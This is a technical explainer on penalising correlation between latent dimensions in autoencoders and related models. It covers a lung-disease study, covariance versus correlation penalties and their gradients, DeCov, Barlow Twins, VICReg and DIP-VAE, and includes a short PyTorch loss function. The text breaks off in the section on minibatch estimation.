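# Penalising correlation between latent dimensions: how it is done, how strongly, and whether the result is easier to interpret

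## What the penalty is for: uncorrelated, independent, disentangled and interpretable codes

A correlation penalty is an extra term in the training objective of a neural network that compresses each input, such as an image or a patient's test results, into a short list of numbers. The penalty grows with the squared correlation between each pair of those numbers, so training favours numbers that do not rise and fall together. People who use it usually hope that each number will then stand for one thing that a person can name. The covariance penalty does the same with covariances, and both are called decorrelation penalties.

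Behrens, Stolz and colleagues (2026) used the penalty in a medical study, *Contrasting Global and Patient-Specific Regression Models via a Neural Network Representation*. They had 76 lung and physiological measurements for each of 217 patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and wanted to find out whether one regression model could predict every patient's quality of life or whether some patients needed a model of their own. A personal model gives most weight to similar patients, but with 76 measurements almost all patients are about equally far from one another, so similarity means little. The researchers therefore compressed the measurements into four numbers and fitted the regressions to those.

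This was done with an autoencoder, a network in two halves. The encoder passes the 76 measurements through layers of 64 and 16 units to four outputs. The decoder mirrors those layers and is trained to rebuild the 76 measurements from the four outputs alone. A patient's four outputs are that patient's code, and each output is a latent dimension, called "latent" because nobody measured it directly.

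An autoencoder starts with random settings, and training adjusts them step by step to lower a single number, the loss. In the lung study the loss has three parts. The first is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the real measurements and the rebuilt ones. The second is smaller when the patient-specific regressions predict quality of life well from the codes. The third is the correlation penalty, which Behrens and colleagues multiplied by a penalty weight of 0.3 before adding it to the rest.

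Most networks take each training step on a minibatch, a small sample of the data drawn for that step. In *LatENSO v1.0* (2026), a model of the tropical Pacific that uses the same penalty, a minibatch is 32 months of climate records, and the penalty's correlations are calculated from those 32 months. Behrens and colleagues had only 173 patients to train on, after setting 44 aside for testing, and used all 173 at every step.

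### Covariance, correlation and the penalty

The covariance of two latent dimensions $z_k$ and $z_l$ is the average product of their deviations from their own means:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_k, z_l) = E[(z_k - E[z_k])(z_l - E[z_l])] = E[z_k z_l] - E[z_k]\,E[z_l]$$

The covariance of two dimensions is positive when they tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Its size depends on the units, so switching a height from metres to centimetres makes the height's covariance with everything else a hundred times larger. The Pearson correlation removes this dependence by dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, which gives a number between −1 and 1. At −1 or 1, the points lie exactly on a straight line. At zero, no straight line helps to predict one dimension from the other.

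The penalty in the lung study is the sum of the squared correlations over all pairs of different dimensions:

$$\mathrm{Loss}_{reg} = \sum_{k \neq l} \mathrm{corr}(z_k, z_l)^2$$

Squaring makes positive and negative correlations count alike, and it means one large correlation adds more to the penalty than several small ones with the same total size. Training with the penalty left little linear correlation between the dimensions. None of the six pairs had a correlation larger than 0.04 in size, and at 0.04 a straight-line prediction of one dimension from the other accounts for 0.16% of its variance. The squares of all six reported correlations, each counted twice as in the formula, add up to about 0.009. Multiplying by 0.3 gives a penalty of roughly 0.003, compared with a reconstruction error of 0.41.

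### Why correlated dimensions are hard to read

The reason to penalise correlation is that two latent dimensions cannot be interpreted separately if they always change together. Schwarz, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *Disentangled latent spaces for reduced order models using deterministic autoencoders* that if changing one latent dimension inevitably changes another, the effect of either one is hard to assess.

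To name each dimension, Behrens and colleagues split the patients at the median and ran a t-test on every measurement, which compares the difference between the two halves with the scatter inside them. They kept the ten measurements with the largest differences. If two dimensions followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, about 86% of patients would fall in the same half on both. The two lists of ten would then look much alike, and the dimensions would get nearly the same name. At a correlation of 0.04, the share is 51%, hardly more than chance. Low correlation also helps the regressions. When two predictors have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each estimated coefficient is more than five times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, which makes it hard to tell which of the two matters.

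The four dimensions are named "airflow obstruction and diffusion capacity", "dynamic vital capacity", "static lung volumes", and "gas trapping and hyperinflation". Each name summarises a list of ten measurements, but the lists overlap. Expiratory reserve volume, the air a person can still push out after a normal breath, is third on the list for the first dimension and seventh on the list for the second, though these two dimensions have a correlation of only −0.03. Forced expiratory volume in litres appears on the lists for both the third and the fourth. Such overlap is possible because one measurement can have a correlation of 0.7 with each of two dimensions that are uncorrelated with each other. The naming is also inconsistent. In the main text "static lung volumes" is the third dimension, while in the appendix the third represents volumes of exhaled air and static lung volumes belong to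 the fourth. This may be only an editing slip, but it is an easy one to make when a name is one reader's summary of ten measurements.

Behrens and colleagues write that the penalty helped to keep the dimensions relatively uncorrelated, "improving interpretability", but they did not measure how readable any of the codes were or compare their model with the same model trained without the penalty. They compared it with principal component analysis and with an autoencoder trained on reconstruction error alone. These comparisons tested how well the four dimensions predict quality of life and, for the plain autoencoder, how stable the ranking of patients is when training starts from different random settings. Their model explained 40% of the variance in quality of life, against 19% for principal components and 15% for the plain autoencoder. They credit the prediction term in the loss for that gain,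 which is reasonable, but the plain autoencoder lacked both that term and the penalty, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The penalty may well improve interpretability, but the low correlations are the only evidence for it in this study.

### Four properties that are often run together

Getting from low correlations to interpretability means crossing several different properties of a code:

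- A code is uncorrelated if the covariance of every pair of latent dimensions is zero. The codes alone are enough to check this.
- A code is statistically independent if its joint probability density is the product of the densities of the single dimensions, $p(z_1, \dots, z_d) = p_1(z_1) \cdots p_d(z_d)$. Knowing some of the dimensions then gives no information about the others.
- A code is disentangled if each dimension responds to one factor of variation and each factor moves one dimension. A factor of variation is a property that varies across the data and that one would like a single dimension to track, such as the size or the position of an object in a picture. Checking this takes knowledge of the factors as well as the codes.
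- A dimension is interpretable if a person can state its meaning and use that meaning to predict what changing the dimension does. Checking this takes people.

Independence is the only one of these properties that guarantees another, which is zero correlation. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) prove that independence implies zero correlation in *Independent Component Analysis*. If two variables are independent, their joint density is the product of their individual densities, so the integral that defines the average of $h_1(z_1)h_2(z_2)$ splits into a product of two integrals for any functions $h_1$ and $h_2$. The average of the product therefore equals the product of the averages. Setting $h_1(z_1) = z_1$ and $h_2(z_2) = z_2$ shows that the covariance is zero.

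Uncorrelated variables need not be independent, as Hyvärinen and Oja show with four points. Let the pair $(z_1, z_2)$ take the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with equal probability. Both means are zero and the product $z_1 z_2$ is always zero, so the covariance is zero, and so is any penalty on correlation. But the variables are dependent, because $z_2$ must be 0 whenever $z_1$ is 1. The average of $z_1^2 z_2^2$ is also 0, whereas independence would require 1/4.

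Independence does not make a code disentangled. Hyvärinen and Oja point out that two independent normal variables of equal variance stay independent under any rotation, so a code can have independent dimensions that each mix size and position equally. Disentangled codes need not be uncorrelated either. Height and weight are correlated among people, so a code with one dimension for each will have correlated dimensions.

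Interpretability is an even looser term. A dimension could respond only to size but rise and fall many times as size increases, and few people could use it to predict anything. Body mass index, by contrast, mixes height and weight, yet any doctor can interpret it. The 76 lung measurements each have an established clinical meaning too, although many are so strongly correlated that Behrens and colleagues summarised them by grouping them by correlation into 21 clusters.

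The literature often treats uncorrelated, independent, disentangled and interpretable codes as the same thing. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) move between these properties in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*. They start with disentangled codes, and list among the benefits that a human expert "may be able to assign meanings to the dimensions". To get such codes, they aim for a distribution that factorises over the dimensions, which makes the dimensions independent. The natural measure of distance from that goal is intractable to optimise directly, so they match covariances instead, and the network is trained with a penalty on correlated dimensions. Each step is sensible, but it replaces the previous goal with a weaker or different one.

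Schwarz and colleagues, who work on fluid flow, treat a correlation matrix close to the identity directly as a sign of good disentanglement. Their reason is that in many physics problems nobody knows the underlying factors, so the tests that need them are unavailable, leaving only correlations to measure. This is a fair explanation of why people report correlations, but it doesn't show that they measure the same thing as those tests.

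### From principal components to deep networks

Uncorrelated summaries of data are much older than deep networks. The statisticians Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling developed principal component analysis (PCA) in the early twentieth century. PCA finds the weighted sum of the original measurements that has the largest variance, then the weighted sum with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The weights are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix. The resulting components are exactly uncorrelated on the data used to compute them, whereas a penalty only brings correlations close to zero.

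Sometimes the components are easy to name. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, apply PCA to nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the variation and weights all nine measurements with the same sign, so it represents overall size. The second accounts for 16.7% and contrasts the three length measurements with the six for height and width, so it represents an aspect of shape. Jolliffe and Cadima note that with more variables, the first few components tend to give sizeable weights to many of them and become difficult to interpret.

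Analysts commonly make principal components easier to interpret by rotating them, choosing the angle that gives the simplest pattern of weights. If two uncorrelated components have variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, rotating them by an angle $\theta$ gives them a covariance of $(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)\sin\theta\cos\theta$. The rotated components are correlated unless the variances are equal or the rotation only swaps or flips the axes. So PCA users have long been willing to give up zero correlation for components they could interpret.

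In the early 1990s, neural network researchers took up the more ambitious goal of making the units of a code independent. *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* (Schmidhuber, 1992) trains a small network for each unit to predict it from all the others, while training the unit to be as unpredictable as possible. Schmidhuber explicitly called independence a stronger criterion than the absence of correlation, and illustrated the difference with a third unit that is on exactly when one, but not both, of the first two is on. If the first two behave like independent fair coins, every pair of units has zero correlation, yet any two of them determine the third. A linear predictor cannot detect this relationship, and a penalty on pairwise correlations would stay at zero.

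The same paper contains a forerunner of today's loss. For users who would accept real-valued units that are "decorrelated (instead of independent)", Schmidhuber proposed minimising an autoencoder's reconstruction error plus a weighted predictability term. *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (Schmidhuber, 2019) later described the goal of the old method as a disentangled code with independent components, as though disentanglement and independence were the same.

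Researchers have also penalised correlation for reasons other than readability. In *Slow, Decorrelated Features for Pretraining Complex Cell-like Networks*, Bergstra and Bengio used an existing criterion for slow, decorrelated features to pretrain an image network, and its error on handwritten digits fell from 1.50% to 1.34%. *Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks*, by Cheung, Bansal and colleagues (2014), introduced the link to named factors. It added a covariance penalty to an autoencoder to separate a written digit's identity from its handwriting style. The penalty acts between the part of the code that holds the label and the rest. Kumar and colleagues remark that, in methods of this kind, the dimensions in the second part can still be entangled with each other. The penalty Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2017 covers every pair of dimensions.

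Both forms remain in use. *scCBGM* (2026), whose full title includes the word "Interpretable", penalises cross-covariance between known concepts and unknown factors in a model for editing single-cell data. Its proof rules out first-order covariance between the shifts in concepts and factors when the underlying code changes along the directions in which the data vary. The proof does not cover dependence of the four-point kind.

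## Writing the penalty into the loss

For a minibatch of $n$ inputs with $p$ measurements each, the full loss of an autoencoder with a correlation penalty is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{np}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x^{(i)} - \hat{x}^{(i)} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{k \neq l} r_{kl}^2$$

Here $\hat{x}^{(i)}$ is the reconstruction of input $x^{(i)}$, $r_{kl}$ is the Pearson correlation between latent dimensions $k$ and $l$ across the minibatch, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. As in the lung study, the second sum counts each pair of dimensions twice.

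In PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, the loss takes about ten lines:

```python
def loss(x, encoder, decoder, weight, eps=1e-8):
    z = encoder(x)                                 # n rows, d columns
    x_hat = decoder(z)
    reconstruction = ((x - x_hat) ** 2).mean()
    a = z - z.mean(dim=0)                          # centre each column
    a = a / torch.sqrt((a ** 2).sum(dim=0) + eps)  # give it length one
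    R = a.T @ a                                    # d-by-d correlation matrix
    off_diagonal = R - torch.diag(torch.diag(R))
    penalty = (off_diagonal ** 2).sum()
    return reconstruction + weight * penalty
```

Each column of `z` holds the values of one latent dimension for all inputs in the minibatch. Once every column has mean zero and length one, the dot product of two columns is their Pearson correlation, so one matrix multiplication gives all the correlations. The small constant `eps` prevents division by zero when a dimension has the same value for every input. Dividing by the column's length also avoids a mismatch that is easy to introduce with PyTorch's standard deviation, which divides by $n-1$ by default. Combining it with an average over $n$ multiplies every correlation by $(n-1)/n$, which shrinks it by about 3% for a minibatch of 32.

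PyTorch computes the gradients automatically, but they have to pass through the centring and the division too. If the code treats the column lengths as constants, the gradient is that of a covariance penalty, which has the weakness described below.

The penalty depends only on the encoder, so it has no direct effect on the decoder's weights. *Disentangled Deep Priors for Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026), which penalises correlations between two groups of latent dimensions, points out that low correlation between the encoder's outputs therefore does not by itself mean that the two groups change different aspects of the decoder's output.

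### Covariance or correlation

Suppose two latent dimensions have the values $z_1 = (-2, -1, 1, 2)$ and $z_2 = (-1, -2, 2, 1)$ on a minibatch of four inputs. Both means are zero and all four products are 2, so the covariance is 2. Each variance is 2.5, so the correlation is 2/2.5 = 0.8. Halving every value of $z_2$ lowers the covariance from 2 to 1 and its square from 4 to 1. The correlation stays at 0.8 because the standard deviation of $z_2$ also halves, so $z_1$ predicts $z_2$ as well as before.

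An autoencoder can halve $z_2$ without changing the reconstruction if the decoder doubles the weights it applies to $z_2$. Shrinking the whole code by a factor of ten divides every covariance by 100 and the covariance penalty by 10,000. A covariance penalty on its own can therefore become tiny without any change in the correlations. Kumar and colleagues note of their own penalty that penalising covariances alone also lowers the variances, because a covariance contains the standard deviations of both dimensions as factors.

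The best-known pure covariance penalty is DeCov, which Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, applied to the hidden layers of image classifiers. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of a layer's units over the minibatch, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DeCov}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert C \rVert_F^2 - \lVert \mathrm{diag}(C) \rVert_2^2\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k \neq l} C_{kl}^2$$

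where $\lVert C \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries of the matrix. Cogswell and colleagues wanted to reduce overfitting, the gap between a network's accuracy on its training data and on new data, and interpretability was not their concern. They noticed that the penalty reaches its minimum when all the weights leading into the layer are zero. This raised the suspicion that DeCov merely works like weight decay, the standard penalty on the size of a network's weights.

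To test this, they trained a network to read two handwritten digits side by side. The left digit gave some information about the right one in the training images but none in the test images. With DeCov the network read 97.99% of the right-hand digits correctly, compared with 96.75% without it and 96.21% with the best setting of weight decay. So decorrelation improved accuracy in a way that shrinking the weights did not. The result is less reassuring for an autoencoder that is meant to produce a readable code, because shrinking the code without changing its correlations makes it no easier to read.

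Penalising covariance still has some advantages. It requires no division, so a nearly constant dimension causes no numerical problems. It also gives little weight to dimensions with little variance, whereas a correlation penalty counts them as much as any other, even though the decoder may ignore them. Covariance makes most sense when another part of the loss fixes the scale of the dimensions.

### The gradient of a squared correlation

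The gradient shows why rescaling cannot lower a correlation penalty. Let $a$ and $b$ be the centred columns of two latent dimensions, so that $r = a \cdot b / (\lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert)$. The quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial a} = \frac{b}{\lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert} - r\,\frac{a}{\lVert a \rVert^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial r^2}{\partial a} = \frac{2r}{\lVert a \rVert}\left(\frac{b}{\lVert b \rVert} - r\,\frac{a}{\lVert a \rVert}\right)$$

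The entries of this vector sum to zero, so centring does not alter it, and it is also the gradient with respect to the uncentred dimension. Rescaling a dimension moves $a$ along its own direction. The effect of such a move is the dot product of $a$ with the gradient:

$$a \cdot \frac{\partial r^2}{\partial a} = \frac{2r}{\lVert a \rVert}\left(\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert} - r \lVert a \rVert\right) = \frac{2r}{\lVert a \rVert}\left(r \lVert a \rVert - r \lVert a \rVert\right) = 0$$

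For the squared covariance $c^2$, where $c = a \cdot b / n$, the gradient with respect to the dimension $a$ is $2cb/n$. Its dot product with $a$ is $2c^2$, which is positive whenever the covariance is not zero, so a small step of gradient descent reduces the norm of $a$.

In the four-input example, the gradient of the squared covariance with respect to $z_2$ is (−2, −1, 1, 2). A descent step of size 0.1 gives $z_2$ = (−0.8, −1.9, 1.9, 0.8), which lowers the correlation from 0.80 to 0.76 and the variance from 2.5 to about 2.1. The gradient of the squared correlation is (−0.192, 0.096, −0.096, 0.192). A descent step of size 1 gives $z_2$ = (−0.808, −2.096, 2.096, 0.808), with a correlation of 0.74 and a variance of 2.52. Unlike the correlation step, the covariance step lowers its penalty partly by shrinking $z_2$.

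The slight rise in variance follows from the geometry of the gradient. A Pearson correlation is the cosine of the angle between two centred columns, and *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) analyses the gradients of such cosines. Its vectors are the codes of single inputs, but the algebra is the same. The gradient is perpendicular to the vector, so a step along it lengthens the vector. The gradient is also inversely proportional to the vector's length, and the change in the cosine from one step falls with the square of the length. Doubling the scale of a latent dimension therefore leaves its correlation penalty unchanged but cuts the effect of each plain gradient step on that penalty to about a quarter. This is a reason to control the code's scale even with a correlation penalty, and *LatENSO v1.0* includes a separate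 term that bounds the size of its code.

The length of the gradient is $2|r|\sqrt{1-r^2}/\lVert a \rVert$. It is largest at a correlation of about 0.71 and falls to zero at 1, so this penalty does not push apart two dimensions that are exact copies of each other. A covariance penalty does not separate exact copies either, because its gradient then points along the dimension itself and only shrinks it. Random starting weights make exact copies unlikely, but the push is also weak for near copies, at 28% of its maximum when the correlation is 0.99.

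Schwarz and colleagues found that near-constant dimensions appeared when they gave a network more dimensions than it needed. They suggest that the correlation penalty forces a dimension to stay close to its mean. The zero dot product also casts doubt on this explanation. Moving all the values of a dimension towards its mean by the same factor leaves every correlation unchanged, so something else in the training must be responsible. The `eps` in the code above creates a small exception, because the calculated correlation falls to half the real one if the sums of squares of two columns shrink to the size of `eps`.

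### Squares or absolute values

Schwarz and colleagues call their model the uncorrelated autoencoder. With $m$ latent dimensions and correlation matrix $R$, its penalty is

$$\frac{\nu}{m^2}\lVert R - I \rVert_F^2$$

where $\nu$ is the penalty weight and $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They report that two earlier correlation losses, one for transferring artistic styles between images and one for estimating the charge of batteries, used the absolute values of the correlations. They chose squares to match the orthogonal autoencoder, an older model they compared theirs with, and did not test the two versions against each other.

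Squared and absolute-value penalties differ in how strongly they push small correlations towards zero. The gradient of $r^2$ contains the factor $2r$, so the push fades as the correlation approaches zero. The gradient of $|r|$ has no such factor, so the push continues until the correlation is exactly zero, where it abruptly changes direction. Absolute values are therefore suitable when many correlations should be exactly zero and a few large ones are acceptable. Squares concentrate the penalty on the largest correlations, which do the most harm to interpretation. They also give a smooth loss and respond less to the small correlations that appear by chance in a minibatch. These properties make squares the better default for most uses, though this recommendation is not based on a direct comparison.

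### Leaving out or fixing the diagonal

The diagonal of a correlation matrix is always one, so $\lVert R - I \rVert_F^2$ penalises only the correlations between different dimensions. The diagonal of a covariance matrix contains the variances, and penalising their squares would shrink them directly. Cogswell and colleagues left out the variances because they saw no reason to want activations with a small range. In their experiments, leaving out the variances made little difference for small networks but made larger ones more stable.

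Leaving out the diagonal removes the direct pressure on the variances but not the indirect pressure from the covariances. To stop that too, the loss has to hold the variances at some value. The orthogonal autoencoder does this with the penalty

$$\frac{\lambda}{m^2}\lVert Z^\top Z - I \rVert_F^2$$

where $Z$ is the matrix of codes, with one row per input. The off-diagonal entries of $Z^\top Z$ are dot products between dimensions and the diagonal entries are their squared lengths, so the penalty is zero when all the dimensions are perpendicular and have length one.

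This version has two problems. The length of a column is a sum over the minibatch, so the scale of the code depends on the batch size. With the 256 inputs per minibatch that Schwarz and colleagues used, a column of length one has values of typical size 1/16. Consistent with this, the orthogonal autoencoder had the smallest latent values of the models they compared. The formula also doesn't centre the columns. The dot product of two columns is $n$ times their covariance plus $n$ times the product of their means, so the penalty matches the covariances only when the means are close to zero. Schwarz and colleagues argue that this holds approximately, given the usual starting weights and losses. Calculating correlations avoids both problems and slowed training only slightly in their test, from 188 to 206 seconds.

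A further option is to set a floor under the variance. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, combine a covariance penalty with the term

$$v(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max\left(0,\; \gamma - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_j) + \epsilon}\right)$$

with $\gamma = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$. The term is positive when a dimension's standard deviation is below about one and zero otherwise. Bardes and colleagues stress that it should contain the standard deviation rather than the variance. The gradient of the variance fades to nothing as a dimension becomes constant, just when the term needs to act, whereas the gradient of the standard deviation keeps its size until very close to zero. By the same reasoning, a term such as $(\mathrm{Var}(z_j) - 1)^2$ keeps a healthy dimension at the right scale but does little to revive one that has already collapsed.

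Even with a correlation penalty, models without a decoder need a term that keeps each dimension's variance above zero, because they have no reconstruction error that would rise when a dimension stops carrying information. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) adds the squared distance between the correlation matrix and the identity to its loss and subtracts a multiple of $\sum_j \log \mathrm{Var}(d_j)$, where the $d_j$ are the model's outputs. As any of these variances approaches zero, its logarithm goes to negative infinity, so the loss grows without limit.

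### The same term against redundancy and collapse

VICReg and related methods use decorrelation to learn image features without labels. They make two distorted versions of each picture, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and train a network to give both the same code. The network could do this by giving every picture the same code, a failure known as collapse. It could also repeat the same information in many dimensions.

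Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, address both problems with a single matrix. Its entry $\mathcal{C}_{ij}$ is the correlation between dimension $i$ for the first versions of the pictures and dimension $j$ for the second versions. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{BT}} = \sum_i (1 - \mathcal{C}_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \mathcal{C}_{ij}^2$$

The first sum is small when each dimension has matching values for the two versions of the pictures. The second penalises correlation between dimensions, but measures each correlation across the two versions.

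Zbontar and colleagues tested replacing correlations with covariances. They trained a simple classifier on the features to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In shorter training runs, its accuracy was 71.2% with correlations and 53.4% with covariances. VICReg also uses covariances but adds the floor on the standard deviation, and with full training it reaches 73.2%, the same as Barlow Twins. This suggests that covariances can work about as well as correlations if something else controls the scale. *Radial-VCReg* (2026) builds on VICReg's three terms.

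None of this is evidence about interpretability. Both methods apply the penalty to the output of extra layers with 8,192 units, but recognise objects using the 2,048 features that feed into those layers. Bardes and colleagues expect decorrelating the 8,192 outputs to reduce dependence among the 2,048 features, but neither method requires anyone to work out what a penalised dimension represents.

### Sum or average over pairs

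Published penalties divide the sum by different numbers, so the same penalty weight can mean something very different from one paper to another. The lung study adds up all off-diagonal entries. DeCov halves the sum so that each pair counts once. VICReg divides it by the number of dimensions $d$, and the uncorrelated autoencoder divides it by $d^2$.

The choice between a sum and an average matters when the size of the code changes. Four latent dimensions give 12 off-diagonal entries, and the 32 dimensions of *LatENSO v1.0* give 992. With a sum, each pair keeps the same weight in the loss as the code grows, but the total penalty can dominate the reconstruction error. Dividing by $d^2$ keeps the total in a fixed range, between 0 and 1 for squared correlations, but reduces the weight of each pair. An average is therefore more convenient for comparing codes of different sizes, while a sum is simpler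 when the size is fixed.

Multiplying a weight in the lung study's formula by the square of the number of latent dimensions gives the equivalent weight in the uncorrelated autoencoder's formula. The lung study's weight of 0.3, with four dimensions, corresponds to $0.3 \times 4^2 = 4.8$ in the uncorrelated autoencoder's formula. A weight of 0.1 in that formula, with ten dimensions, corresponds to $0.1 / 10^2 = 0.001$ in the lung study's.

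The same choice applies to the reconstruction error. The code above averages the squared errors over all measurements. Summing them instead would make the error 76 times larger for the lung data, so the penalty weight would have to rise from 0.3 to 22.8 to keep the same balance. Cheung and colleagues sum the squared errors over all the pixels of an image, which is probably partly why their covariance penalty has weights as high as 10 for digits and 1,000 for faces.

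### All pairs or only pairs between two blocks

Penalising every pair makes sense when no dimension has a meaning in advance. When part of the code already has one, it may be enough to penalise the pairs that link this part to the rest. XCov, the penalty of Cheung and colleagues, does this for a block $\hat{y}$ that predicts a known label and a block $z$ for everything else:

$$\mathrm{XCov} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(\hat{y}_i^{\,n} - \bar{y}_i)(z_j^{\,n} - \bar{z}_j)\right]^2$$

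where $N$ is the number of inputs in the minibatch. The expression in square brackets is the covariance between one label output and one other dimension. The full loss adds XCov to the reconstruction error and the error in predicting the label.

In their experiment with photographs of faces, the first block had seven outputs, one for each labelled facial expression, and the second had 793 dimensions. When they trained with XCov and then changed the expression in the first block, the decoder produced the same person with a different expression. Without XCov, the change had no effect on the picture, because the other 793 dimensions also carried information about the expression and the decoder could reconstruct the picture without using the label.

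Cheung and colleagues judged this by looking at the pictures, since no standard test existed, but it is easy to spot a decoder that ignores the label altogether. They also found that the penalty was unnecessary when the second block had fewer than ten dimensions, because a block that small has little room for information the label already supplies. But such a narrow network was much harder to train, and the wide code with the penalty gave much better reconstructions.

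A block penalty also has fewer terms. The face network has 7 × 793 = 5,551 pairs between the blocks, compared with 319,600 pairs among all 800 dimensions. But the 793 dimensions can remain correlated with one another.

*Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) penalises the association between features for disease and features for demographic characteristics. It centres the features separately for images with and without the disease, so that the average difference between these two groups does not count as an association to remove. It also blocks the gradient to the demographic features, so the penalty changes only the disease features. A second penalty acts on the distances between images in the two sets of features, because removing the association between individual features may still leave demographic structure in those distances.

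### Mean code or sampled code

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the penalty can apply to either the mean code or the sampled code. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each latent dimension instead of a single value, and the means form the mean code, $\mu(x)$. During training, the decoder receives a sampled code, which the network draws at random around the mean code using those variances. After training, people usually read the mean code.

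The law of total covariance links the two:

$$\mathrm{Cov}[z] = E[\Sigma(x)] + \mathrm{Cov}[\mu(x)]$$

Here $z$ is the sampled code and $\Sigma(x)$ is the covariance matrix of the noise around the mean code for input $x$. Most VAEs add the noise independently in each dimension, so $\Sigma(x)$ is diagonal. The noise then increases the variances of the sampled code but leaves its covariances equal to those of the mean code.

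Kumar and colleagues built two penalties on this equation. Training a VAE normally means maximising a quantity called the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is high when the decoder rebuilds the inputs well and the distribution of the code for each input stays close to independent standard normal variables. Their first method, DIP-VAE-I, maximises

$$\mathrm{ELBO} - \lambda_{od}\sum_{i \neq j}\left(\mathrm{Cov}[\mu(x)]_{ij}\right)^2 - \lambda_d\sum_i\left(\mathrm{Cov}[\mu(x)]_{ii} - 1\right)^2$$

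The first penalty lowers the covariances between dimensions of the mean code. The second pulls each variance towards one, to make up for the shrinking that the first would cause. DIP-VAE-II has the same form with the covariance matrix of the sampled code:

$$\mathrm{ELBO} - \lambda_{od}\sum_{i \neq j}\left(\mathrm{Cov}[z]_{ij}\right)^2 - \lambda_d\sum_i\left(\mathrm{Cov}[z]_{ii} - 1\right)^2$$

Since the noise affects only the variances, the $\lambda_{od}$ term has the same value in both methods for any given encoder. The methods differ only in which variance they pull towards one. In DIP-VAE-II, it is the variance of the mean code plus the average variance of the noise, so the mean code can shrink as long as the noise grows enough to keep the sum near one.

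Suppose two dimensions of the mean code each have variance 0.1 and their correlation is 0.8, while the noise has an average variance of 0.9. The sampled code then has variance one in each dimension and a covariance of 0.08, so its correlation is also 0.08. DIP-VAE-II's penalty is close to zero, although the correlation in the mean code, which people will read, is 0.8. DIP-VAE-I would add a penalty of $\lambda_d(0.1 - 1)^2 = 0.81\lambda_d$ for each dimension. If the mean code's variances then rose to one and the correlation stayed at 0.8, the covariance would rise from 0.08 to 0.8 and its square from 0.0064 to 0.64.

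Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, found this difference in trained networks. They calculated the covariances of the codes for 10,000 images and combined them into a single measure that is zero when there is no correlation. The measure was consistently low for the mean code with DIP-VAE-I, but with DIP-VAE-II it was low on some datasets, such as coloured 3D shapes, and not on others, such as photographs of a robot arm.

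This favours DIP-VAE-I for anyone who wants to read the mean code, but Kumar and colleagues give a reason to prefer DIP-VAE-II when there are more latent dimensions than factors of variation. DIP-VAE-II can leave the surplus dimensions unused, whereas DIP-VAE-I forces every dimension of the mean code to have variance one. This keeps all the dimensions in use, and the network may then split one factor across several of them.

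Kumar and colleagues also suggest penalising third-order moments, which include the averages of products of three centred dimensions. Such a term would detect the dependence in Schmidhuber's example of three units, where the third is on when exactly one of the other two is. It would still miss the dependence in Hyvärinen and Oja's four-point example, where all third-order moments are zero.

If the penalty is on correlations rather than covariances, the mean code is safer to use. An encoder could lower the sampled code's correlations just by adding noise, which increases the standard deviations in the denominator. In the example with variances of 0.1 and 0.9, the squared correlation is 0.64 for the mean code and 0.0064 for the sampled code. *Disentangled Deep Priors for Bayesian Inverse Problems* accordingly calculates its correlation penalties from the encoder's means.

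## Estimating correlations from a minibatch

The penalty is meant to use correlations across the whole dataset, but each training step estimates them from a single minibatch. In a small sample, unrelated dimensions appear correlated by chance. Because the penalty squares the correlations, positive and negative chance correlations don't cancel out, and the estimated penalty is too high on average.

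The size of the excess follows from geometry. After centring, a column of $N$ values has entries that sum to zero, so it lies in a space of $N-1$ dimensions. If the values are independent draws from a normal distribution, the column is equally likely to point in any direction in that space. The squared cosines of its angles with $N-1$ perpendicular axes add up to one, so each averages $1/(N-1)$. A correlation is such a cosine, so taking the second dimension's column as one of the axes gives, for two unrelated dimensions,

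$$E[r^2] = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

The table applies this to a code with 32 latent dimensions, which has 992 off-diagonal correlations. The last column gives the chance that a minibatch estimate has the wrong sign when the true correlation is 0.1. When the sign is wrong, the penalty pushes the true correlation away from zero.

| Minibatch size | Average $r^2$ by chance | Typical size of $r$ by chance | Sum over 992 entries | Wrong sign at a true correlation of 0.1 |
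|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.33 | 110 | 38% |
| 32 | 0.032 | 0.18 | 32 | 29% |
| 128 | 0.008 | 0.09 | 7.8 | 13% |
| 256 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 3.9 | 5% |
| 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.1% |

This floor does less harm than its size suggests. For normally distributed dimensions with a small true correlation $\rho$, the average is approximately

$$E[r^2] \approx \frac{1}{N-1} + \frac{N-2}{N+1}\,\rho^2$$

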